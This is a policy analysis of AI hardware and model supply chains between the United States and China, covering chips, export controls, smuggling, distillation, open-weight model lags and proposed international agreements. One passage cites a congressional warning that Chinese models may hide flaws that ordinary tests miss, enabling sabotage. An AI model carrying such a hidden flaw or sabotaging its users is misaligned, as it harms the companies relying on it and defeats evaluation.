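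Huawei plans to start selling its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, a 2026 article in The Straits Times. It has brought the training version forward by nine months, but *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admits it cannot meet demand. In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, which would partly make up for SMIC's larger transistors. The first Ascend built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's equivalent.

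### How much computing power China has

Estimates of China's AI computing power depend on which chips they include. Epoch AI calculated that, excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and finds that about 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72 percent in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese firms rent abroad and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world total, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

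Estimates of the split between Chinese and foreign chips in China depend on what they count. TrendForce expected in August that domestic suppliers would capture nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented foreign chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The two figures are compatible because a market-share estimate can leave out smuggled and rented chips, and China's existing stock includes many chips bought in earlier years.

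Other Chinese firms also supply AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese firms delivered a total of 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, about twice Huawei's production. Even if the other firms' chips were as good as Huawei's and their output grew as fast, China's total for 2026 would be below 8 percent of Nvidia's.

Individual data centres show a similar gap. Huawei's large site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American one, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

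### Rules on selling chips to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that stayed within the limits, such as the H20. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. China had used its leverage over rare-earth magnets to get the restrictions loosened. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to resume the chip sales to get Chinese magnets moving again, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm.

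In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, with officials reviewing applications case by case. The chips had to pass through the United States so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

China then held up the imports itself because it wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. The United States had reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200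 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered the mainland in all.

On 17 November Nvidia said it would stop selling H200s to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The American government had approved the sales (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had championed them, had resigned the week before the announcement. He has since returned, but Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, do not expect Nvidia to go back to its old policy.

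### Smuggled and rented chips

Restricted chips reach China mostly through companies in other countries that buy far more than they seem to need. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power and more than sixteen times the number of H200s that have arrived legally.

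Trade statistics support the claim that smuggling is substantial. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues found an even larger mismatch between Chinese and Taiwanese records. Some of that mismatch is innocent, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was first shipped. Many servers also contain no AI chips. But some shipments averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than ordinary servers cost.

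SemiAnalysis concludes from its own supply-chain data that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about 1.1 million of them. That is within Epoch AI's range, although the two estimates cover different periods and newer chips do more work per watt.

Renting chips is simpler, and until recently it was generally legal. A company outside China buys the chips, installs them in a country such as Malaysia, and lets a Chinese firm use them over the internet. American officials confirmed in May 2026 that chips going to overseas branches of Chinese companies had required licences since 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But a non-Chinese owner with Chinese customers did not need a licence.

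A new American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts rental too. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or three racks of B300s, far too few to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above this level have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

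Nvidia had already begun to tighten its own terms. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company set its overseas partners a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese use. After the rule came out, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related projects. Congress may go further with the Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House.

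### Why new chips matter more than old ones

A country that already has many chips may seem safe from an embargo, but its advantage fades quickly while the frontier is growing. Suppose the computing power used to train frontier models grows by a factor of g each year. A fixed stock that matches the frontier today will, after t years, cover

share of the frontier = 1 / g^t

If g is 4, the stock covers 25 percent of the frontier after one year and about 6 percent after two. Epoch AI's latest estimate for chip sales is lower, with the computing power sold each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the stock would cover 16 percent of the frontier after two years.

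| Annual growth | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 2.5 times | 40% | 16% | 2.6% |
| 1.2 times | 83% | 69% | 48% |

Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while, because frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power and can take a larger share. But Epoch AI argues that sustaining that growth would eventually require chip production to accelerate, when the industry is already investing almost $1 trillion a year. The 2.5-fold rate is therefore a better guide to long-run growth.

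If the total computing power of AI chips sold grows steadily by 2.5 times a year, the past year's chips account for 60 percent (1 − 1/2.5) of all the computing power ever sold. A supplier that controls new shipments can therefore cut a buyer's share of the world total by 60 percent in a year by halting shipments to that buyer, even though the buyer keeps the chips it already owns. The supplier can resume shipments if the buyer changes its behaviour, but it can't take back chips it has delivered. Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 equals less than 3 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output.

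This leverage would weaken if growth slowed. If growth were 20 percent a year, a buyer could rely on its existing chips for several years, as Russian factories do with old machine tools.

Efficiency gains also weaken this leverage. Suppose the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A country with only 1 percent of the chips such a model needs today could train it after ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years. By then the leaders would have better models, so an embargo could still preserve their lead, but it would only delay the country in gaining a particular ability, such as finding software flaws.

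Some improvements instead make old chips obsolete sooner. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have faster memory and better connections, which matter a great deal for agents, so buyers need new hardware to get those gains.

### How hard AI chips are to replace

The features that protect ASML also protect advanced chips, because nobody can mass-produce the best ones economically without ASML's machines. The best chips also improve quickly. Nvidia claims its new Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell.

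Other features favour China. The market is enormous, and the government can steer customers towards domestic suppliers. China has a strong electronics industry and experienced chip designers. Buyers can make up for inferior chips by linking more of them and using more electricity, which China can supply more easily than most countries. Engineers can test a chip in weeks, so qualifying one takes far less time than qualifying an airliner engine.

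Switching from Nvidia to Huawei chips is still difficult because most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Huawei's equivalent is much less mature. SemiAnalysis reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek delayed training a model because of problems with Huawei chips. Such problems should become less common as more engineers use Huawei's software.

Suppliers have the least control over resale. A B300 costs about $40,000 and fits in a suitcase, so it is much easier to smuggle than a machine tool, but it also loses value much faster.

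This suggests that China will have chips adequate for many uses before 2030 but will need longer to produce them in quantities that rival American supply. How long China takes to replace that supply depends mostly on CXMT's memory production and the progress of Chinese lithography, neither of which Huawei controls.

### Preserving a lead or building a rival

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls. The history of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supports his argument. In December 2024, the last month before American restrictions on HBM took effect, Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese customers. At eight stacks per chip, that was enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than all the Ascends Huawei made in 2025. If China had been able to keep buying at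 even a fraction of that rate, memory would not be holding Huawei back now. The episode also shows that controls are less effective when buyers have time to stockpile.

Huang argues that the controls give Chinese firms a protected market. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding China was "a disservice to our country". Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but Huawei's revenue from AI chips did rise, from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Futurum. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen below 60 percent by 2025.

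Huawei currently sells every chip it can make, so an H200 sold to China probably adds to the country's computing power instead of displacing an Ascend. Nine allowances of 100,000 H200s would exceed Huawei's entire output for 2026. Huang's argument will be stronger if Chinese memory production catches up with demand, because Nvidia's sales could then take customers from Huawei.

Software is an exception, since Chinese engineers can improve Huawei's programming tools even while chips are scarce. But allowing Nvidia back into the Chinese market would not necessarily stop that work. Beijing limited H200 imports after Washington approved them, and it would probably keep reserving part of the market for domestic firms.

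The controls on memory and chipmaking tools are better justified than the controls on finished chips because they limit how much Huawei can produce, however many customers it has. A ban on finished chips alone would send customers to Huawei and leave it free to supply them. Together, the controls have preserved a large American lead in computing power, but they have also created a Chinese rival that will be a greater threat to Nvidia once it can get enough memory.

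*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) supports some restrictions but warns that badly designed ones would damage American interests. The November rule could do so if it drives data centres in Malaysia or Brazil to buy Huawei chips, though Huawei has few to spare.

### Checking where chips are

A government that restricts chips by destination needs to know where they go. In late 2025, at the American government's request, Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented chips to Chinese firms. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

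Location verification would let the chips answer the question themselves. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server measures how long this takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance is

distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

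If a chip in Malaysia responds to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it must be less than 300 kilometres away. The nearest large Chinese island, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its response but cannot make it seem closer, unless someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to respond from a machine closer to the server.

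The location check is approximate because cables rarely run straight and networks add delays. A chip far from any trusted server may fail the check even if it is where its owner says it is. Verifying chips worldwide would therefore require servers near most large data centres. But inspectors only need to know which country a chip is in, and they could visit sites where chips fail.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with some form of location verification. Nvidia has developed optional software that can do this. The company opposes any remote "kill switch", arguing that hackers could exploit it. Verification does not need one, since a missing chip could count against its owner's next licence application. Foreign customers may still distrust American chips that report their location. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia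 over alleged tracking functions and "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which the company denied.

Chips already in use may lack the necessary features, but this matters less each year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold annually, chips sold in the first two years after a requirement took effect would account for 84 percent of all the computing power ever sold. Remote rental is harder to deal with, because a check on a chip in Malaysia would give the same result whether its user was in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. Officials would need the data centre's customer records to find out who was using it.

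## AI models and training skill

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. A copy performs identically and costs almost nothing to make. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each is one byte, a 10-gigabit connection can transfer the whole model in under 40 minutes, whereas China needed more than thirty years to copy the Spey engine, even with help from Rolls-Royce.

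### What a download includes

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who only wants to run the model avoids most of the barriers that protect makers of engines and scanners. Every copy works, so yield does not matter. Training has already made the parts work together, so users have nothing to integrate. A user who has tested one copy knows how others will behave on similar hardware and software, although a company still has to check that the model suits its own work.

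*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that developers of closed models, which users reach only over the internet, can monitor users, ban some of them or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses these options and can withhold only its next model.

Running a large model still takes chips. Holding Kimi K3 in memory at one byte per parameter would take at least ten of Nvidia's B300s, worth about $400,000. Serving many users takes far more. Nathan Lambert reports in his newsletter Interconnects that Moonshot, the model's developer, had to pause new subscriptions soon after the release.

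A downloaded model also comes without much of what a competitor would need to train a successor. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Lambert writes that China's training-data industry is still far behind Anthropic's billion-dollar data budgets. Gradient Flow argues that American developers also learn from customers who do serious work, because failures in that work provide data for training better models, which attract more such customers. Companies that run downloaded copies on their own servers give the developer much less of this feedback.

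### How much training skill is tacit

If training skill were mostly tacit, it could keep challengers out for years. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much it matters. They collected the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimated this equation:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

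Compute is the number of calculations used in training. The period term measures progress that all developers share, the developer term measures a company's lasting advantage, and the model term is whatever remains. Dividing a developer's term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the compute multiplier that its skill was worth, relative to small developers. Microsoft's term is 1.41, so its skill was worth about 60 times as much compute. DeepSeek's was worth 2.3 times as much.

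Skill accounted for much less of the progress at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to compute, which grew about 5,000-fold over the period. Shared technical progress contributed only a 7.5-fold gain. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to computing power.

The study counts good data and "teacher" models as part of a company's skill, so a high estimate may partly reflect learning from a better model. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too uncertain to rule out that they have no advantage. The data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

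The variation within companies is better evidence of tacit skill. Among the main developers' models, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th, even after controlling for developer and period. Specialisation explains some of this gap, but a company with a reliable written recipe would presumably get more consistent results.

Companies seldom describe their failed training runs, but their spending on experiments is useful indirect evidence of them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can read their competitors' published work. Money does not guarantee success either. In July 2026 Lambert ranked Moonshot's best model above those of Google DeepMind and Meta, which have access to far more money.

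Developers also pay high salaries to experienced people. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some take know-how with them when they change jobs, but Epoch AI notes that researchers move in both directions, so leaders benefit as well as followers.

Competitors have reproduced AI advances quickly, which is evidence against tacit knowledge being a large barrier. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, about four months later. These delays are similar to the six months that British and French laboratories needed to match the Canadian laser, and much shorter than the twenty years that Western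 scientists needed to repeat the Russian sapphire measurements.

Secrecy gave OpenAI a longer head start than the difficulty of copying did. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on the Redwood Research blog, note that the work behind o1 existed by November 2023, ten months before its release. They guess that an AI company's private information is worth about as much for AI safety as seeing 2.5 months into the future. A competitor might value the same access more highly.

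*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), finds that algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents and people, but that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. An idea that can be explained in one conversation is a secret rather than a tacit skill, and it no longer protects its owner once someone reveals it. Companies can divide knowledge among separate teams, but the strictest forms of separation would substantially restrict normal research.

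Many ideas are public. In late 2024, academic researchers helped develop gated delta networks, a more efficient way for models to handle long texts, and Kimi K3 uses a related design. Moonshot says its design changes, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor.

### Measuring the lag

Most estimates put the best open-weight models between three and ten months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the open-weight leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

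The lag therefore grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so a single reading is unreliable. If a new leading open model arrived every 90 days and was always 64 days behind on arrival, the average lag would be 109 days. Epoch AI instead averages the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and gets four months. It counts an open model as caught up if the closed one is not significantly better. When it requires the open model to have a higher score, the average rises to six months.

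Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't practise on.

Other studies measure particular abilities. Mozilla used data from the research group METR on the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by the time humans need for them. AISI tested hacking skills on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, including one where an attack took 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from Zhipu, was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the long attacks. For most of 2025, open models had been six to ten months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate index of hacking ability and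 a newer model, GLM-5.3.

| What the study measured | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| General ability, average for January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
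| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

All of these lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking lag from the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Replacement time depends on the forward-looking lag, which could be longer if the follower is slower to make the next advance.

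The measurements also leave out most unreleased models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. Five months later, an American developer found comparable ability to build complete attacks in Zhipu's newest open-weight model, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. The report concludes that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Barry's estimate of six to seven months is compatible with this, because a model can match a competitor at one task before it catches up across a whole index.

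Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than their compute would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used about 11 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Yet they scored 150 and 148 respectively, a difference within the margin of error. If compute were all that mattered and the frontier's training compute grew fourfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 20 months behind (ln 10 / ln 4 = 1.66 years). The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but even a large error would leave much of the difference unexplained.

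### Distillation

One possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek openly trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs. On a difficult mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

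Distillation takes little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of distilling its models. According to the House report, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide a user's location, to collect outputs from American models.

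It is unclear how much distillation contributed. The House report says that much of China's apparent progress depends on it, while Lambert thinks it played at most a small part in Kimi K3, based mainly on the model's quality and his impression of the team. Epoch AI's intermediate estimate seems the most plausible. It suggests that distillation can narrow a tenfold compute gap severalfold but not close it, partly because reasoning models also have to learn by large-scale trial and error.

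Sellers of AI models are vulnerable to distillation because a competitor could use any answer a model gives as training material. Engine makers do not have this problem, since an airline learns almost nothing about casting turbine blades by flying with them. The surest defence is to keep the best models private or sell them only to trusted customers, which means giving up revenue. This defence would also take effect slowly against a competitor that had already collected billions of tokens.

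Access to the strongest closed models is therefore a modest source of leverage. Buck and Anders point out that distillation makes open developers' methods look more advanced than they are. If American companies could really cut off access to their models' outputs, open developers' lag would probably grow, though nobody knows by how much.

### American companies with Chinese models

American companies also depend on Chinese models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, an article for The Record, that the House report examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The Republican chairs of the two committees compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

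IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimates that replacing one, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.

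This gives China less leverage than the comparison with Huawei suggests. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing and have no commercial agreements with them, so the developers have no contract to cancel. The companies' copies would keep working if China stopped publishing models. The House report warns that users can adapt, rename and pass on a model until its origin is hard to trace. That would make it hard for Washington to remove Chinese models and for Beijing to cut off access to them.

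China could still withhold future models. According to the House report, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. But American companies would have an alternative in Ergo, a model that Raschka puts about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon released its weights on 1 December, eleven days after the House report. DoorDash's estimate suggests that switching could take six months, but the company could keep using its old model in the meantime.

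The comparison with Huawei fits the security risk better. The report warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. A hidden flaw could give China influence over American companies through sabotage rather than control of supply.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of controlled exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The prohibited technologies include those behind large models trained on sensitive national data and behind AI agents for defence and important government work, in both cases only the core technology.

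According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft export controls cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers use a model on the developer's servers. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The public could comment until 15 November. A consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) says that exporters have to register immediately, but that in most cases control does not mean a ban.

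By exempting public technology, China accepts that it can't recall what its companies have published. The exemption for API access is more useful to a government that wants leverage, because a developer can cut off an API customer at any time. Officials may just have wanted to protect a growing export business, but this exemption favours supply that China can withdraw.

If Beijing used this leverage by stopping Chinese developers from publishing their best models, foreign companies would have less reason to build on Chinese technology. The developers originally published their weights to win users and feedback, according to Lambert, and in July Xi Jinping publicly committed the country to open-source AI.

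### A chokepoint or a head start

The predictors give very different results for running a published model and for matching the best closed model. As before, "strong" means strong protection for the supplier.

| Predictor | Running a published model | Matching the best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit skill | Weak: the file contains the results of the skill | Medium: followers usually need months |
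| Interdependent parts | Weak: training has already combined them | Medium: data, methods and chips affect each other |
| Pace of the frontier | Medium: an old model works but soon lags | Strong: the leaders improve constantly |
| Cost of failure and length of qualification | Weak: most users can test a model quickly | Medium: a failed run wastes time and compute |
| Market size against entry cost | Weak: the weights are often free | Medium: the market is enormous, but so is the cost of chips |
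| Number of supplier countries | Weak: several countries publish weights | Medium: American firms lead, but Chinese firms are close |
| Tolerance for inferior substitutes | Weak: cheaper models can do most routine work | Strong for cyberattack and defence, weak for routine work |
| Durability and resale | Weak: files do not wear out, and copying is free | Strong: the developer can end access |
| Challenger's industrial base | Weak: users need only chips and ordinary engineers | Medium: China has skilled researchers but too few chips |

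These ratings support the view that models offer no lasting chokepoint. A company that withholds its best model from a capable competitor can expect that competitor to have a comparable one within months, and ordinary customers may not need the best. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief says that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Mozilla promotes open technology, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models can now do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

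Even so, a lead of a few months can matter a great deal when progress is fast. If the length of task that models can complete doubles at a steady rate, the leader's advantage is

advantage = 2^(lag / doubling time)

Mozilla finds that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so the leading closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to two months and the lag stayed the same, that ratio would rise to 4.6. But the lag might also shrink. Mozilla finds that task length for open models has been doubling every 3.9 months, and if both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This forecast is fragile, especially if open models improve partly by learning from closed ones.

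A short lead is most useful when its owner has a specific use for it, and would be of little use for holding another government to a ten-year promise. AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Defenders who had a stronger model several months earlier could find and fix many flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

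The lead could last longer if developers use their best models to speed up their own research. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that some important systems may never be released. Competitors could not then distil them, and outsiders could not measure the lag. But a company would need a lot of computing power to run many copies of such a model as researchers, so its lead would still depend on its supply of chips.

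## What control of AI hardware could buy

A lead in AI models lasts only months, while a lead in chips may last for years. Most proposals for using supply-side leverage in an international AI agreement therefore rely on hardware. A country would receive chips, computing services or finished models in return for accepting limits on the AI it develops or letting inspectors check what it is doing.

### From atoms to chips

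*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an arrangement for AI modelled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which called for promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. The United States and its allies would lead it. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI systems to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer countries, and stop non-members from undermining the agreement. A recipient might choose subsidised use of models, reserved computing capacity, help with training its own experts, or cash. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from advanced chips and models.

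Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import the most advanced chips only if its AI regulation met the standards of a new international agency. Suppliers would begin by registering chips, and he thinks reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough at first. Later they would record every change of owner, so that the last known holder would be responsible for a missing chip. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers has between 6 and 59.

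Some later proposals are harsher. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would cap the computing power members use for training, subject their AI chips to inspection and deny chips to non-members. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, want the United States to threaten to throttle trade to get China to agree to a mutual slowdown. They think China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. CNAS (2025) has a milder plan, under which the United States would help the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia with secure data centres.

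| Proposal | Offer | Condition | What the supplier can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Chips, models and other benefits | Safety regulation and no help for non-members | Chips, cloud computing and models |
| Belfield | Advanced chips | Regulation that meets international standards | Advanced chips and the equipment to make them |
| *An International Agreement* | Restraint by all members | Training limits and inspection of chips | Chips and chipmaking inputs |
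| Goldstein and Salib | A slowdown by both countries | China slows down too | Trade |
| CNAS | Secure data centres and AI applications | Security safeguards | Chips |

American export licences already carry some conditions. Under the January 2026 rule on H200 chips, an independent American laboratory must check every shipment, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The exporter must also certify that the buyer will not give undisclosed users models trained on the chips without permission. These conditions mainly concern who gets the chips and models, not how powerful the models may be.

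### When access is worth something

An offer of access has value only if the recipient cannot get an adequate substitute and believes the supplier will keep its promise. Suppose foreign chips are worth $10 billion a year more to a country than the best substitute, and the attached limits would cost it $4 billion a year. The country has to obey the limits before it knows whether the chips will keep coming. If p is the chance that they will, the offer is worth accepting when

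p × 10 > 4, or p > 40 percent.

If domestic chips improve until foreign ones are worth only $5 billion a year more, p has to exceed 80 percent. Once the difference falls below $4 billion, even a completely reliable supplier has to ask for less.

A country that accepts the limits may still break them later. Suppose breaking them would gain it $25 billion, each year without chips would cost it $10 billion, and it would need five years to replace the supply. A cut-off would then cost it $50 billion, so it has good reason to comply. But if the supplier has already delivered four years' worth of chips, a cut-off would cost only $10 billion. The supplier therefore has to spread deliveries over time and be able to stop them after a breach.

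The supplier also has to discover the breach early. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) includes a simple model of an agreement between countries that might otherwise race for dominance in AI. The agreement is stable under three conditions. Early detection must keep a cheater's chance of winning at or below 75 percent. Countries must see at least a 10 percent chance that an uncoordinated race would end in catastrophe, and they must not value winning at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

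A rough calculation gives similar thresholds. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0, cheating is worth

0.90 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

which is about the same as complying. If withholding chips cut the cheater's chance of winning to 50 percent, cheating would be worth only about 0.68. But a government that ignored the risk of catastrophe and thought victory was worth 3 would still cheat, because 0.50 × 3 is 1.5.

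### Weights, chips and services

Some forms of access are much easier to withdraw than others:

| What the supplier provides | What the recipient keeps after a cut-off | When the cut-off hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working model | When the model becomes outdated |
| Chips | Every chip already delivered | Within a year or two, if the frontier keeps growing quickly |
| Maintenance and software updates | The installed machine or program | After weeks or years, depending on the product |
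| Cloud computing | Its own data and earlier results | Immediately |

Model weights are the worst thing to offer in return for continuing restraint, because the supplier can withhold only the next model once it has handed them over. O'Keefe warns that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep both the weights and the chips it had received.

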